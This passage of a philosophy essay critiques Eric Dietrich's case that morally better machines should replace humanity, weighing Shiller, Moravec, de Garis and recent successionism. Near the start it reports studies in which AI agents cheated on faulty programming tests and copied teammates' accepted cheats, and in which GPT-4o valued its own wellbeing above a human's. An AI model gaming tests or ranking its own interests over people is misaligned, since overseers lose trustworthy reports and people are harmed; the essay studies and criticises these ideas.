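Language models are the closest thing to a test of premise (4). Dietrich imagined finding the algorithms of the human mind and removing the bad ones, but developers instead trained networks on enormous amounts of human writing and then adjusted their behaviour with further training. The models have no evolutionary past, but they learn from the writing of people who do. They can explain at once why slavery is wrong, as Dietrich predicted, but only because people had already worked it out and written it down.

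Machines can give moral advice that people rate highly. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with answers by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah in "The Ethicist", his *New York Times* column. The 900 American participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. However, the study measured only what people thought of the advice, and a machine can give good advice without following it.

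In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked AI models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people in different countries, and calculated how much weight each outcome carried. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, and that its own wellbeing mattered more than that of a middle-class American. Dietrich would call these invidious distinctions, meaning that they treat some beings as mattering less without a good reason. A model's answers to forced, hypothetical questions may not predict what it would do, and GPT-4o is now an old model. But the result is awkward for Dietrich because it suggests that training can produce biases of its own. An American company made GPT-4o, so the lower weight on American lives does not reflect the usual human preference for one's own group.

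The best recent evidence about how machines behave comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade working around the test and told agents to report a task they could not complete. In one experiment, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

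Dietrich attributes people's loyalty to their groups to evolution, yet these agents followed their group into wrongdoing without any evolutionary history. They may have taken the label as permission. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. But Vaid suggests that the agents may instead have learned from the record a method that worked, which would explain why so many copied cheats marked as rejected. The experiments covered only one kind of programming task, and the researcher planted the first cheat in most of them.

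Claude Opus 5.5 behaved much better, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This suggests that the bad behaviour is not inevitable, although in another study an older Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did. So premise (4) could still be true. But Dietrich expected machines to be better mainly because they had not evolved, and the evidence suggests that their behaviour depends heavily on how people train them and where they work.

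### Weinberg's Problem

Premise (3) is that human-level intelligence is worth preserving because of its art and science. In 2007 Dietrich considered the objection that good machines would produce neither. He named it Weinberg's Problem after the physicist Steven Weinberg, who wrote in 1977 that "the more the universe seems comprehensible, the more it also seems pointless."

The objection is that Dietrich's machines would have no occasion for awe, even if they were capable of it. To keep them from drawing invidious distinctions, people would give them a purely scientific outlook from the start. Humans came to science through myth and mystery, but the machines would never have thought that the sun was a god or that thunder came from Thor's hammer. Some scientific problems would seem harder to them than others, but none would seem profound. They would look after the planet and perhaps build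 better versions of themselves, stopping once they had engineered "a race of Buddhas."

Dietrich mentions three quick replies: that scientific materialists can feel awe, that life can have meaning without awe, and that people can do science and art without being inspired by it. He sets these aside because he thinks they miss the central problem. His main reply is that the machines would discover philosophy. They would be conscious and unable to explain why. They would see the world both from their own point of view and objectively, and would find, as the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued, that moving between the two creates paradoxes. They would notice that Aristotle's biology is obsolete while his philosophy is still worth discussing. Dietrich thinks they would begin to feel wonder when they asked why these philosophical problems never go away.

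He defended the underlying claim in "There Is No Progress in Philosophy" (2011), which argues that philosophers are still struggling with the problems of the earliest Greek thinkers. The paper examines Colin McGinn's explanation that human minds are not equipped to solve these problems, and Nagel's that the problems come from the clash between subjective and objective points of view. In the 2011 chapter, Dietrich describes humans as "epistemically bounded", or limited in what they can know, and he expects the machines to surpass them intellectually. If McGinn is right, the machines might solve the problems and run out of things to wonder at. The reply to Weinberg's Problem is safer if Nagel is right, because any conscious being that can also think objectively would face the same clash.

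Dietrich may have dismissed the last of his quick replies too soon. AI systems now prove major theorems, and nobody had to establish first that they felt wonder. But people still wanted the answers, and it is less clear that machines without wonder would keep looking for them after people were gone. We also cannot tell from the mathematics whether such machines would make art. Dietrich thought humans might not care much for machine art.

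Machines that feel nothing might be able to continue science, which would be enough if science is worth preserving only for its discoveries. But if part of its value lies in someone being amazed by those discoveries, humanity's successors must be conscious, and Dietrich gives little reason to be sure they would be.

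## Would better machines make human extinction right?

Suppose Dietrich is right that people ought to improve, that evolution limits how far they can, and that machines could preserve human-level intelligence without human vices. He still has to show that people should build the machines and then die out. In 2011 he gave each of these two steps little more than a sentence.

### Building better beings

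Dietrich writes that the machines' moral superiority "saddles us with a moral duty" to build them. This is hard to believe as a general rule. A couple who would probably raise unusually kind children have no duty to have any, let alone as many as possible. Most people would accept the weaker claim that anyone who creates a new mind should try to make it a good one. This may be enough for Dietrich, because he predicts that people will build intelligent machines anyway if they can.

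Good machines would not by themselves make humans any better. If engineers added a billion kind machines to the world, people would commit as many murders as before unless the machines stopped or replaced them. So if the aim is to reduce harm, nearly all of the benefit depends on what happens to humans afterwards.

### Living alongside the machines

Dietrich describes two futures. In one, people fail to build their replacements and nature eventually wipes them out, as it has 99 percent of species. In the other, people build the machines and then go extinct. He omits a third future, in which people build the machines and survive alongside them.

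A future in which people live alongside the machines looks attractive on Dietrich's own assumptions. The machines would be kinder than people and soon more intelligent, and he says they would not kill anyone. They could protect forests and fisheries and notice sooner when a child was in danger. They would also make natural human extinction less of a loss, because art and science would survive it whenever it came, so there is no reason to bring it about early.

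Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, planned in detail how humans and machines could share the future in *The Age of Robots* (1993) and again in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994). Automated companies would do all the work, and human voters would tax them to pay everyone a pension, lowering the retirement age "towards birth". Laws built into the companies' software would keep them honest, and the most powerful machines would live in space. Anyone who wanted to become such a machine would have to give up the vote, the pension and the right to live on Earth.

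Dietrich could not accept all of Moravec's view. Moravec has few qualms about keeping superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", since engineers could build them to enjoy it. But if the machines are conscious and matter as much as people do, denying them a vote seems unfair. Even if they were free, they might still help people because they sympathized with them.

Dietrich could answer that people would go on doing harm, and that machines trying to prevent it would at some point be ruling people rather than helping them. Child abuse and rape mostly happen in private, so machines could prevent them reliably only by watching every home. To protect animals, they would have to close most farms against the owners' wishes.

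How bad that would be depends on what people lost. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They stress that someone can lose control at one level and keep it at another. If machines stopped people from clearing a rainforest, those people would lose some control but could still choose their work, friends and religion. Surveillance of every home would take away much more of their control, but concern for human freedom would still be an odd reason to prefer a world without humans.

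Humans would still do some harm under any supervision. But Dietrich admits that the machines would be "not perfect angels" either, so if any harm at all justified extinction, it would justify theirs too. He therefore has to weigh harm against good. The good in human life includes friendship, play and ordinary pleasure as well as art and science. A smaller, supervised population would also do far less damage than 8 billion people do now. Dietrich does not try to show that such a population would do more harm than its members' lives are worth.

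### Killing, forced childlessness and voluntary decline

Dietrich does not say, in either the 2007 essay or the 2011 chapter, who would have to agree to extinction. He writes as if "we" were one person who could decide to leave. The possible ways of bringing about extinction also differ enormously.

Killing everyone would be a far worse crime than any Dietrich wants to prevent, and he lists murder among humanity's evolved vices. Preventing all births would kill nobody, but it would require force against everyone who wanted children. In 1976 India's government sterilised about six million men, many of them under pressure, and they were a small fraction of the country's population.

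Voluntary decline is much easier to defend, because nobody wrongs a child by not conceiving it. If everybody stopped having children now, the last humans would die within about 120 years. If couples averaged one child each, every generation would be about half the size of the one before. The population would fall from 8 billion to 8 million in ten generations, or roughly 300 years, and to one person in about 1,000 years. In 2007, Dietrich saw a moral case for a much earlier extinction.

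A voluntary decline would probably not end the species. If just 10,000 people refused to take part and their population doubled every 30 years, it would exceed 10 billion after 600 years. Anyone who insisted on extinction would eventually have to use force against the refusers. If Dietrich rejects force, he has to accept that some humans may remain.

Even a decline that everyone chose could hurt those who lived through it. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler imagines that everyone becomes infertile but nobody dies early. He argues that many people would lose heart, since much of what they do, such as looking for a cure for cancer, matters to them partly because other people will come after them. Machine successors would help with some of this, because they could finish a mathematician's work, but they would have no use for a cancer cure.

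### Shiller's argument from well-being

Derek Shiller reaches a similar conclusion more carefully in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He does not mention Dietrich in his notes. He considers how well people's lives go rather than how well they behave, which is Dietrich's concern.

Dietrich assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness. He also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave out human defects, by which he means ageing and disease as well as cruelty and bias.

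Shiller then starts from a principle that many people accept, that it would be wrong to wreck the climate for profit. Yet a different policy would have led different couples to meet and have children, so the victims would owe their existence to the policy that harmed them. He concludes that what matters is how well off future people are, whoever they turn out to be. Under his Future Nonmaleficence Principle, people must not benefit themselves in ways that do far greater harm to future generations. Under his Future Beneficence Principle, they should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when they can do so at a comparatively small sacrifice. Both principles apply even if the choice changes who will exist.

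He argues that anyone who accepts the rule against harm should accept the rule about benefits too, despite the objection that harming people is worse than failing to help them. If each policy leads to different people, no particular person ends up worse off, so the rule against harm can only be a rule against choosing the lower level of well-being, and that is just as much a reason to choose the higher one. He adds that most long-term policies do some harm, so a morality that ignored future benefits might forbid nearly all of them.

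The last point shows that future benefits count for something, but not that they count as much as harms. An intermediate position is that people must leave their successors decent lives but need not make them as happy as possible. This would explain why wrecking the climate is wrong, but it would not require anyone to replace decent human lives with blissful artificial ones.

Shiller also argues that the land, energy and effort that support humans could do more good by supporting artificial beings with better lives. He concludes that once people can make such beings, they should "engineer the extinction of the human race" and leave those resources to the artificial beings. He sees this as an extension of Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life.

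Unlike Dietrich, he says how extinction should happen. He rules out force and suicide. Artificial children would replace human ones over a generation, or each human generation would be much smaller than the last. Nobody would lose the right to have children. He claims only that replacement would be "the good and decent thing", and leaves open whether people who refused to take part would be doing anything wrong.

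Shiller answers three objections:

- **Imperfection makes life deeper.** He agrees that an achievement may mean more if failure was possible. But designers could give artificial beings whatever imperfections were good for them, and humans are unlikely to have ended up with the ideal amount by luck.
- **Technology could perfect humans instead.** He thinks that it would be easier to start from scratch, and that even perfect humans would need food and a great deal of space.
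- **Humans add to the world's diversity.** He replies that artificial beings could be far more varied, and that humans have destroyed much of nature's variety. If necessary, people could keep "a token number of human beings" in small communities.

The concession about token communities matters because a species with a small population is not extinct. It also leaves open how small the population would have to be. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy, so machines that could live in space would gain little by taking over the human share. Shiller could reply that even this share would do more good if the machines used it. But then the machines would have to give way whenever someone designed happier ones.

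Shiller's principle also applies only when the sacrifice for living people is comparatively small. For many of them, giving up human children and grandchildren would be one of the greatest sacrifices imaginable. Shiller expects the last humans to have the company of their artificial offspring, but nobody knows how much that would comfort them.

Dietrich and Shiller could disagree sharply about what to do. If people became perfectly virtuous, Dietrich would have no reason to replace them, but Shiller still would if machines could be happier. In a note, Shiller also suggests eradicating all animal life on Earth to make room for artificial creatures, an idea he finds about as plausible as replacing humans. That would defeat Dietrich's purpose of letting other species live.

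Shiller grants that readers may treat the paper as a reductio, meaning that its conclusion is so unacceptable that one of its assumptions must be false. He suggests that a sceptic could deny that people can make artificial minds or know that they have done so, that machines could replace what is valuable in humans, or that people owe much to future generations. Dietrich says that rationality forces his conclusion on us, but he does not consider that a rational reader might find the conclusion less believable than the premises and reject a premise.

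### Machines as children and as gods

Moravec thinks of the machines as humanity's children. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, a summary of his book *Robot*, he calls them "ourselves in more potent form". He says people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute", after a comfortable retirement. In a 1995 interview in Elon University's predictions database, he said that robots would not mean human extinction, any more than a new generation of children means the extinction of their parents.

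The comparison is incomplete because children usually carry on the human species when their parents die, whereas a generation that left only robots would end it. Parents also do not have to earn their place by contributing, and most children would be horrified at the suggestion that they should.

Moravec said in the same interview that the market would offer people the change without imposing it. They would buy a housecleaning robot, then one that learns, then one that seems to understand them. But buying each robot does not amount to consenting to the end of the species, and people who refused to buy could still lose their place in the world because others bought.

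Dietrich has a further reason to reject the future Moravec predicts. Moravec expects machines in space to compete for matter and energy, and thinks those that fall behind are "likely to be eaten". He hopes that most will stay decent because cheats would get a bad reputation, but says that Darwinian selection will remain "the final arbiter". Dietrich blames evolution for human vice, and if his own machines copied themselves and competed, they could evolve vices too.

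Hugo de Garis, who was trying to build an artificial brain in Brussels, cared more about the machines' greatness than their goodness. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001), he called future godlike machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects. He predicted that billions of people would die in a war between "Cosmists", who wanted to build artilects, and "Terrans", who feared that the machines would exterminate humanity. He counted himself as both. But though he admitted that it sounded monstrous, he thought that never building an artilect would be a greater tragedy than losing the human species, because one artilect would be "worth" a trillion trillion trillion people.

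He does not justify the number, but a later calculation suggests where it may have come from. In *The Artilect War*, a 2008 paper, de Garis estimated the brain's processing speed from its neurons, the connections each one has and the signals per second at each connection:

10¹¹ × 10⁴ × 10 = 10¹⁶ bits per second

He thought an artilect the size of an asteroid could perform 10⁵² calculations a second, which is 10³⁶ (a trillion trillion trillion) times as many as a human brain. But if worth depended on processing speed, the supercomputer Frontier, which performs more than 10¹⁸ calculations a second, would already be worth at least a hundred people, and nobody believes that.

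De Garis also gives the Terrans a good argument about consent, which is that the Cosmists would be selfish to risk the lives of people who never agreed to the experiment. The same objection applies to Dietrich's plan, because everyone would bear the consequences if he were wrong about how moral the machines would be. When de Garis asked his audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the danger, each side usually got between 40 and 60 percent. People who attend a talk on godlike machines are not a random sample, but even among them he found nothing close to general consent.

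### Human worth apart from moral merit

In 2011 Dietrich wrote that human intelligence is worth preserving, "but our moral limitations mean that we aren't". This makes people's claim to exist depend on how well they behave, which is not how we normally think. A hospital treats a thief with pneumonia, and having kinder neighbours does not make his life pointless.

Dietrich's own account of morality counts against the idea that better machines would make human extinction right. The Copernican turn is a response to others' fears, hopes and pains. Flawed people have these as much as good people do, so a machine that had made the turn would see that flawed people matter too. This gives people now alive a strong claim against being killed or forced to remain childless. It does not rule out a voluntary decline in population, because people who never exist have no hopes that could be disappointed.

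Someone might reply that superior machines would matter more than people, a possibility Eric Schwitzgebel discusses in *Superhuman Moral Standing*. If moral standing depends on the capacity for pleasure, a machine capable of vastly more happiness might deserve much greater weight. If it depends on rationality, a vastly more rational machine might too. But humans also differ in these capacities, and most of us don't think that a cheerful or clever person's life counts for more.

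There is also attachment to humanity itself, which Shiller compares to biases in favour of one's own sex or race. In "The Human Prejudice" (2006), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagines wise and fair-minded aliens who conclude that things will never improve in this part of the universe until humans are gone. He thinks the only question left for a human would be "Which side are you on?" The aliens' reasoning is very close to Dietrich's, though Williams was not writing about him.

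Loyalty to humanity cannot justify everything, since people have used loyalty to their group to excuse terrible crimes. But people can be loyal to humanity without harming anyone else. G. A. Cohen argued in 2011 that people have reason to keep a valuable thing even when they could replace it with something somewhat better. On that view, someone can admit that the machines would be better and still reasonably want humanity to continue.

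In *Machine Ethics and the Idea of a More-Than-Human Moral World* (2011), which cites Dietrich's 2007 address, Steve Torrance compares several views of who matters morally. A human-centred ethics puts people first. An information-centred ethics bases moral standing on intelligence and information processing, so machines can belong to the moral community. Biocentric views extend moral concern to living things, and ecocentric views extend it to whole ecosystems. Torrance sees an obvious tension between the information-centred view and the two ecological ones, although all three challenge the idea that ethics revolves around humans.

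Dietrich's complaint about humans is largely ecological, while his remedy of replacing them with machines relies on the idea that a mind is a kind of computation. The remedy conflicts with the complaint if the machines need mines and power stations where other species live. An ecological ethics also does not have to call for human extinction. Torrance opens with a passage in which the scientist James Lovelock urges people to keep their technology and use it wisely, for the sake of the Earth's health.

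### Successionism in 2026

Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. It has become more visible in the AI industry. In a 2023 talk, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that succession to AI is inevitable and that people should prepare for it, not resist it. *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner where the host told his guests, who all worked in AI, that their generation would be the last that needed to think about having children biologically. He expected people to upload their minds instead. The story comes from one guest's paraphrase, so it is weak evidence of how common the view is.

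The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella promotes the idea of a "worthy successor", a phrase Moravec had used in 1993. Faggella means an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. He cares more about whether it is conscious and can keep developing new powers than about whether it is kind. His standard therefore differs from Dietrich's, although both think only some machines would deserve to take over.

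Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, suggested in "The Memetics of AI Successionism" (2025) that the idea of machines succeeding humanity spreads partly because it comforts people who are building something that could end humanity. He may be right, but that would not show the idea is wrong, so opponents still have to explain what would be lost if humans disappeared.
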